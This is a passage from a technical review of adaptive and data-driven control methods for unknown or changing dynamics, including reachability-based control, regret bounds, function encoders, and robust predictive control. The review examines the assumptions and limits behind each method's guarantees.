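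In a later case study, an F-16 was diving towards the ground. Djeumou reports in *On-the-fly, data-driven reachability analysis and control of unknown systems* that DaTaControl prevented the collision using only measurements from the dive and elementary laws of physics.

### Learning to walk and fly in one trial

Planning only one step ahead works poorly for a robot whose legs have to work together over a whole stride. In *Learning How to Reach, Swim, Walk and Fly in One Trial*, Djeumou and Topcu (2021) extended the method to plan several steps ahead. The extended method can also handle dynamics that depend on powers and products of the controls, instead of requiring each control's effect to be proportional to its size.

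The control method was tested on a simulated robot arm, a swimming robot, a running robot and the F-16. It learned from one continuing trial and performed comparably to two reinforcement learning algorithms, D4PG and SAC, that had trained on millions of interactions. It outperformed the aircraft's tuned controller and a method that identifies equations from data on the F-16's ground-avoidance task.

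Each side had an advantage in the comparison with reinforcement learning. D4PG and SAC had vastly more data, and Djeumou and Topcu argue that neither could have learned anything from a single trial. But their algorithm was given laws of physics that the other two were not. It also used limits on variation that they had estimated from data, so the strongest form of their guarantee does not apply to the experiments.

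### How fast can the losses shrink?

In *On-the-fly control of unknown nonlinear systems with sublinear regret*, Vinod, Israel and Topcu (2022) describe a controller that learns the cost of each control directly instead of learning the dynamics. They assume a known limit on how fast the slope of the cost function can change. After each step, the controller learns the cost of the control it applied and the slope of the cost function at that point. It uses these and the known limit to calculate a lower bound on the cost of every other control in every other state.

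The controller then picks the control with the smallest lower bound on the cost. If the cost turns out to be that low, the choice was good. If it is higher, the new measurement raises the lower bound around that choice, and the controller is less likely to repeat the mistake.

Regret at each step is the extra cost compared with the best control in the same state. After T steps, the average regret is at most a constant times T^(−2/d), where d is the total number of state and control dimensions. The state may need extra dimensions because the method describes a heading by its sine and cosine. In the unicycle task, d is 6, so the bound falls as T^(−1/3). Halving the bound takes 8 times as many steps, and cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many.

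No method with the same information can improve on this rate in the worst case. Vinod and colleagues prove this by constructing a system that keeps moving to states unlike any it has visited, so old data never help much. A damaged aircraft may have far more than six dimensions and only a few minutes in the air, in which case the bound guarantees little.

They also simulated the landing of a damaged DC-9 from 50 metres, after ten steps of random control. The version with the regret guarantee landed the aircraft, but the aircraft oscillated on the way down because the controller was exploring. Another version, which averages the upper and lower bounds on cost, has no such guarantee, but it landed in far fewer steps and matched the path of a one-step controller that knew the dynamics. The theory assumes exact measurements of the slope, although rough estimates were good enough in the simulations.

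### Aiming only at states within reach

These guarantees all compare the controller with an ideal one that looks no further ahead, so the controller can still fall into the trap described in the 2017 paper. Shafa, Meng and Ornik make the same criticism in *Reachable Predictive Control*: a myopic controller can aim for a state that the system cannot reach and hit an obstacle on the way.

DaTaReach calculates where the system might end up, so a designer can see which areas to keep clear. To choose a destination, a controller needs one that the system can certainly reach. Shafa and colleagues therefore look for states that the system could reach under all dynamics consistent with the available information. The controller makes small changes to its control inputs to learn the local dynamics, picks a waypoint among these states, steers towards it and repeats the process.

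The certain region is small when the dynamics vary quickly. Suppose, in a simple case, the controls can change the state at a rate of 2 per second and the limits on how fast f and g vary add up to 0.5. The controls might then lose all their known strength at a distance of 4, and nothing is guaranteed beyond that. If the limits added up to 2, the distance would be 1.

Shafa and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated vehicle carrying a delicate load around obstacles, over dirt, gravel and grass. The vehicle had to keep its speed between 2.2 and 2.8 metres per second to avoid damaging the load. The controller was not given the vehicle's dynamics, but it used the obstacles' known positions to plan a path in advance and relied on known limits on how fast the dynamics vary.

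## What guarantees remain when the assumed bounds or the trained model are wrong?

The CCMLE considers only histories that satisfy the rate bound ε. If the environment changes faster than that, the true history is excluded, and more data will not help the agent find it. For example, with ε at 0.01, a probability can rise by at most 0.5 over 50 steps in any history the CCMLE considers, so none of these histories can match a true rise from 0 to 1 in that time.

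The agent also becomes overconfident. After ten steps without trying an action, it allows for a drift of 0.1 in each probability. If the environment changes by 0.02 per step, the real drift may be 0.2. The uncertainty bonus is then too small, and the agent may retry the action too late.

### Three tests with a wrong rate bound

Ornik and Topcu tested the CCMLE with a wrong bound on two versions of the patrol task, in which opposite movement actions swap their effects, and on the drifting-balloon task.

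| Test | Assumed bound | Largest true change per step | CCMLE error | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, swap over 50 steps | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Patrol, swap in one step | 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Drifting wind | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

The patrol errors are averages over all transition probabilities, and the wind errors are averages of the largest error at each step. After the sudden swap, the CCMLE's model was entirely correct again within about 40 steps and stayed correct. Counting had a larger error 50 steps after the swap than the CCMLE had after 25.

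Theorem 5 assumes a correct bound, but its argument requires only that every try gives the same outcome once the environment has settled and that the rate at which the estimate can change is limited. The swap came at step 20, so the estimate is still guaranteed to be correct for any action the agent tries from step 120 onwards. To achieve this, the CCMLE misestimates the past. If its estimate of an action's chance of moving the agent south is 1 at step 60, the bound forces the estimate for step 0 up to at least 0.4, although the true value was 0. This does not harm an agent that needs only the present probabilities.

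The argument does not cover the wind test, where outcomes stay random. The true probabilities there changed by 0.01 to 0.04 per step, so the bound of 0.03 was only sometimes wrong. With that bound, the average error was the same as with a correct bound of 0.05.

These tests compared the CCMLE only with counting, which is a weak baseline. After the sudden swap, a sliding window of 40 steps would also have been exactly right 40 steps later. In the wind test, the wind turned through about two full circles, so the counts reflected an average over all directions. Giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter, without using any data, would have produced an average error of about 0.39, slightly better than counting. The CCMLE clearly improved on that, but a well-chosen window might have done so too. Ornik and Topcu also tested a wrong bound only for estimation, so the loss in performance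 for an agent that plans with the resulting estimates remains unmeasured.

### Limiting the total change instead

One sudden jump is enough to violate a rate bound. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Gajane and Auer, 2019) instead uses V, the total change over the run. Each step adds to V the largest change in any action's expected reward and the largest change in any action's transition probabilities, summed over the possible next states. In the patrol task, V is 2 whether the actions swap in one step or over a hundred, because one outcome's probability falls by 1 in total and another's rises by 1.

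Their algorithm estimates probabilities by counting and puts a margin of error around each estimate, widened to allow for change. Among all the MDPs within these margins, it picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for it. If that reward is too optimistic, the agent finds out by following the policy. The algorithm also discards its data and restarts on a schedule, with phase i lasting i²/V² steps, rounded up. If V is 2, the tenth phase lasts 25 steps and the twentieth lasts 100.

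The earlier regret bound for scheduled restarts, V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) times a constant and a logarithmic factor, comes from this algorithm and holds with high probability. The constant grows with the number of states and actions and with the diameter, which is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another under the quickest policy. No algorithm can improve on the powers of V and T. If V is fixed, making the run eight times as long roughly halves the bound on average regret per step.

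This guarantee is useful only in extremely long runs. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret cannot exceed T, so a bound above T is uninformative. For an MDP with two states, two actions, a diameter of 2 and a V of 2, the bound at 95% confidence first drops below T after more than 200 billion steps. The algorithm may perform well much earlier, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

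The theorem also assumes that the algorithm knows both V and how much change each phase contains. For a sudden failure, this means knowing roughly when it will happen. The approach can therefore handle jumps that exceed a rate bound, but only if they are expected.

Ornik and Topcu suggested combining the CCMLE with the method of Ortner and colleagues. That method has a guarantee on the reward, even when the agent does not know the reward function in advance, but it estimates by counting. The CCMLE estimates better in the simulations but has no guarantee on the reward. Combining them would require a margin of error around the CCMLE that contains the true probabilities with high probability, and Ornik and Topcu have no such bound for outcomes that stay random.

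### Learning the possible behaviours in advance

An agent can also prepare for change by learning beforehand how a system behaves under many different conditions. During the run, it then only has to work out which behaviour it is facing. Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Transfer of Neural ODEs*, do this with a function encoder, which writes unknown dynamics as a weighted sum:

f(x, u) = c₁g₁(x, u) + … + cₖgₖ(x, u)

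Here x is the state and u the control. Each basis function gᵢ is a neural network that outputs a rate of change, and a numerical integrator turns this rate into a predicted movement. A network used this way is called a neural ODE, after the ordinary differential equations it stands in for.

Training requires many sets of data, each recorded under one fixed condition, such as a drone carrying a particular load. For each set, the training algorithm calculates the best weights and measures how well the weighted sum of the networks' outputs predicts the data. It then adjusts the networks to reduce the error across all the sets. After training, the networks stay fixed, and the agent can adapt to a new condition by calculating new weights from a little new data, using averaging or least squares.

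Suppose a car is coasting and training has produced two basis functions for its deceleration, the constant 1 and v²/100, where v is the speed. (Basis functions learned in practice have no such simple formulas.) The car slows by 1.5 metres per second squared at a speed of 10 metres per second, and by 3.0 at a speed of 20. The weights must therefore satisfy c₁ + c₂ = 1.5 and c₁ + 4c₂ = 3.0, so c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 0.5. The model then predicts a deceleration of 5.5 at a speed of 30. Two measurements are enough because training has already fixed the shapes of the functions.

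Ingebrand and colleagues tested the method on two robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, a two-legged runner and a four-legged "ant". They varied limb length, friction and control strength without giving the model these values. With 100 basis functions, the method needed 200 data points, or about seven seconds of movement, and calculated the weights in milliseconds. Its long-range predictions were more accurate than those of a single neural ODE, which had learned roughly the average behaviour of all the training robots. They were also more stable than those of a neural ODE that received the hidden values as input.

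On a simulated quadrotor of unknown mass, the method used 2,000 data points and again predicted best, with slightly larger errors for light quadrotors. The controller could hover the quadrotor with any of the models, including the single neural ODE, but the function encoder's better predictions made the control smoother, with fewer corrections.

### Dynamics that no weights can fit

Now suppose the car is on a surface where its deceleration is 0.15 times its speed. It slows by 1.5 at a speed of 10 and by 3.0 at a speed of 20, as before, so the model gets the same weights and fits both measurements exactly. But at a speed of 30, the car slows by 4.5, while the model predicts 5.5. If the agent measures at all three speeds, least squares changes the weights to about 1.29 and 0.37, and the model is still wrong by about 0.24 at a speed of 20. More data cannot remove this error, because a weighted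 sum of a constant and a square cannot form a sloping straight line.

The new dynamics lie outside the span of the basis, the set of all its weighted sums. In *Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu (2025) point out that least squares then gives the best approximation the basis allows, but some error must remain. They also prove that a large enough basis of neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem does not give the number of basis functions needed or guarantee that training will find them.

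Their simplest test shows how much depends on the basis. They trained models on quadratic functions with coefficients between −3 and 3. The function encoder also fitted quadratics with coefficients up to 20, because these are still weighted sums of the training functions. Given a cubic, an encoder with three basis functions returned the best-fitting quadratic. An encoder with 100 came reasonably close to the cubic, because quadratics need only three dimensions and least squares could use the other 97 to fit the new shape. Training had not prepared those extra dimensions for cubics, so a designer could not have counted on the close fit.

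A harder test used ant robots. The training robots had limb lengths and control strengths between 0.5 and 1 times the default values, and the test robots had 1.5 to 2 times the default. The function encoder had the best stable accuracy, although two other methods were close. One of these, an autoencoder, was briefly the most accurate early in training but got worse as it fitted the training robots more closely, and a designer with data only from those robots cannot tell when to stop training.

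In the 2024 paper, Ingebrand and colleagues also tested the method outside its training range. They trained on Van der Pol oscillators with a parameter between 0.1 and 3.0, and the predictions remained reasonable at 4.0. But this parameter only scales one term of the equation, so the new dynamics were still a weighted sum of the old ones. The test shows that the method can extrapolate within the span of the training dynamics, which is much easier than handling an unfamiliar kind of behaviour.

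To cover an aircraft that loses a wing, the training data would have to include similar damage, so engineers would have to foresee it at least roughly. They could simulate the damage, but Ingebrand and colleagues say it is unclear how well a basis learned in simulation will represent real systems. The researchers also want a more thorough theoretical analysis before anyone uses the method on real robots, for example to find the confidence bounds that a safety guarantee needs.

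### Updating the weights during the run

The 2024 method calculates the weights once from a batch of data, so they don't adjust if the ground later turns to ice. In *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time*, Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025) update the weights after every measurement. Their method, recursive least squares, works like a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. It keeps an estimate of the weights and a covariance that describes their uncertainty. At each step it predicts the next movement, compares the prediction with what happened, and corrects the weights in proportion to the error.

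The correction is large when the weights are uncertain and the sensors are precise. Suppose a weight is estimated at 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a new measurement with a standard deviation of 0.1 points to 1.5. The filter moves the estimate 80% of the way, to 1.4, and reduces its standard deviation to about 0.09.

The filter's corrections shrink as its confidence grows, so it would eventually adapt as slowly as counting. Ward and colleagues therefore include a forgetting factor, which reduces the influence of old measurements at every step. With a factor of 0.98, a measurement from 50 steps ago has about 36% of the influence of a new one. The right factor, like the right length for a sliding window, depends on how fast the environment changes.

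In an off-road driving simulator, Ward and colleagues recorded 15 minutes of driving on each of eight surfaces, ranging from pavement to ice, and trained eight basis functions. Starting with all weights at zero, the model took about five seconds on ice to match one fitted beforehand to 100 data points from the same surface. In one simulated run across pavement and ice, the robot avoided the obstacles and completed its route with this model, but hit the obstacles with a model trained by MAML, a common method that adapts a neural network by gradient steps. MAML works poorly with small amounts of streaming data. On a Van der Pol oscillator, its error was only 4% lower than that of a model that did not adapt.

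The team then drove a small wheeled robot around cardboard boxes at an ice rink, over bare ice and a patch of turf. They used only three basis functions so that the onboard computer could keep up. The function encoder predicted the robot's movement more accurately than the other models, but the planner kept control of the robot with all of them, including the one that did not adapt. Ward and colleagues note that differences between surfaces matter less at the robot's moderate speed. The training data included 19 minutes on ice and 16 on turf, so the experiment tested only how fast the filter finds the weights for familiar surfaces.

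Other recent work uses the same representation. In *VertiAdaptor* (2026), a vehicle on rough terrain fits the weights to a small buffer of its latest driving data. *Zero-Shot Function Encoder-Based Differentiable Predictive Control* (Iqbal, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a function encoder with control policies learned offline for a family of systems.

### Staying safe under every plausible model

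Ward and colleagues' planner uses only the current best estimate of the weights and ignores their uncertainty, which Topcu and Thorpe propose to take into account. The estimate and its covariance define a set of plausible weights, each of which gives a different model of the system. A robust model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead and revises its plan as it goes, must then meet the safety requirements under all of these models.

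Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 metres per second and its braking deceleration, under the plausible models, is between 3 and 5 metres per second squared. In the worst case it needs 67 metres to stop, so the controller has to start braking at least that far from an obstacle. If new data narrow the range to between 4 and 4.5, 50 metres are enough. A controller built for a fixed range of models would still have to allow 67 metres. Topcu and Thorpe report that their method satisfied its constraints in experiments on robotic and aerospace systems while adapting as fast as the controller acts, but their abstract gives no figures.

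The abstract does not state the conditions for the guarantee either, but the method implies several. The true dynamics must lie within the span of the basis, or the designer must know how large the remaining error can be. If the dynamics lie outside the span, the covariance in Ward and colleagues' filter does not reflect the resulting error. It depends on the assumed sensor noise and the values of the basis functions, not on the prediction errors, so it shrinks just as fast when the model is wrong.

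In the coasting car example, if the agent measures the deceleration 100 times at each of the two lower speeds, with a noise of 0.1 per measurement, the model predicts a deceleration of 5.5 at a speed of 30. The 95% margin is about 0.06 either way, but the true value is 4.5. A controller that prepared for every model in that range would still expect the car to slow down much faster than it does.

The guarantee also depends on the noise, which Ward and colleagues assume is Gaussian and of known size. Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so any bounded set of plausible weights will sometimes miss the true ones, and safety can hold only with some probability. A set that contains the true weights 95% of the time at any one step may well miss them at some point during a long mission. A constant sensor bias is worse, because the set then shrinks around the wrong weights.

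The earlier paper *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) proves that, under suitable assumptions, a system will with high probability satisfy all its constraints at all times during a mission. Its neural network also learns features beforehand and adapts only its last-layer weights during the run. If the system cannot reach its goal safely at first, it gathers data until the set of plausible models is small enough for it to do so.

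A sudden change during the run is harder to handle. When a vehicle drives onto ice, the true weights may jump out of the plausible set and stay outside it until the filter catches up. In the driving simulator this took about five seconds, in which a vehicle at 20 metres per second would travel 100 metres. To stay safe during that time, the controller would need a set wide enough to include the new weights before the change happened. The designer would therefore have to know in advance how far the weights can move, much as the CCMLE requires a known ε.
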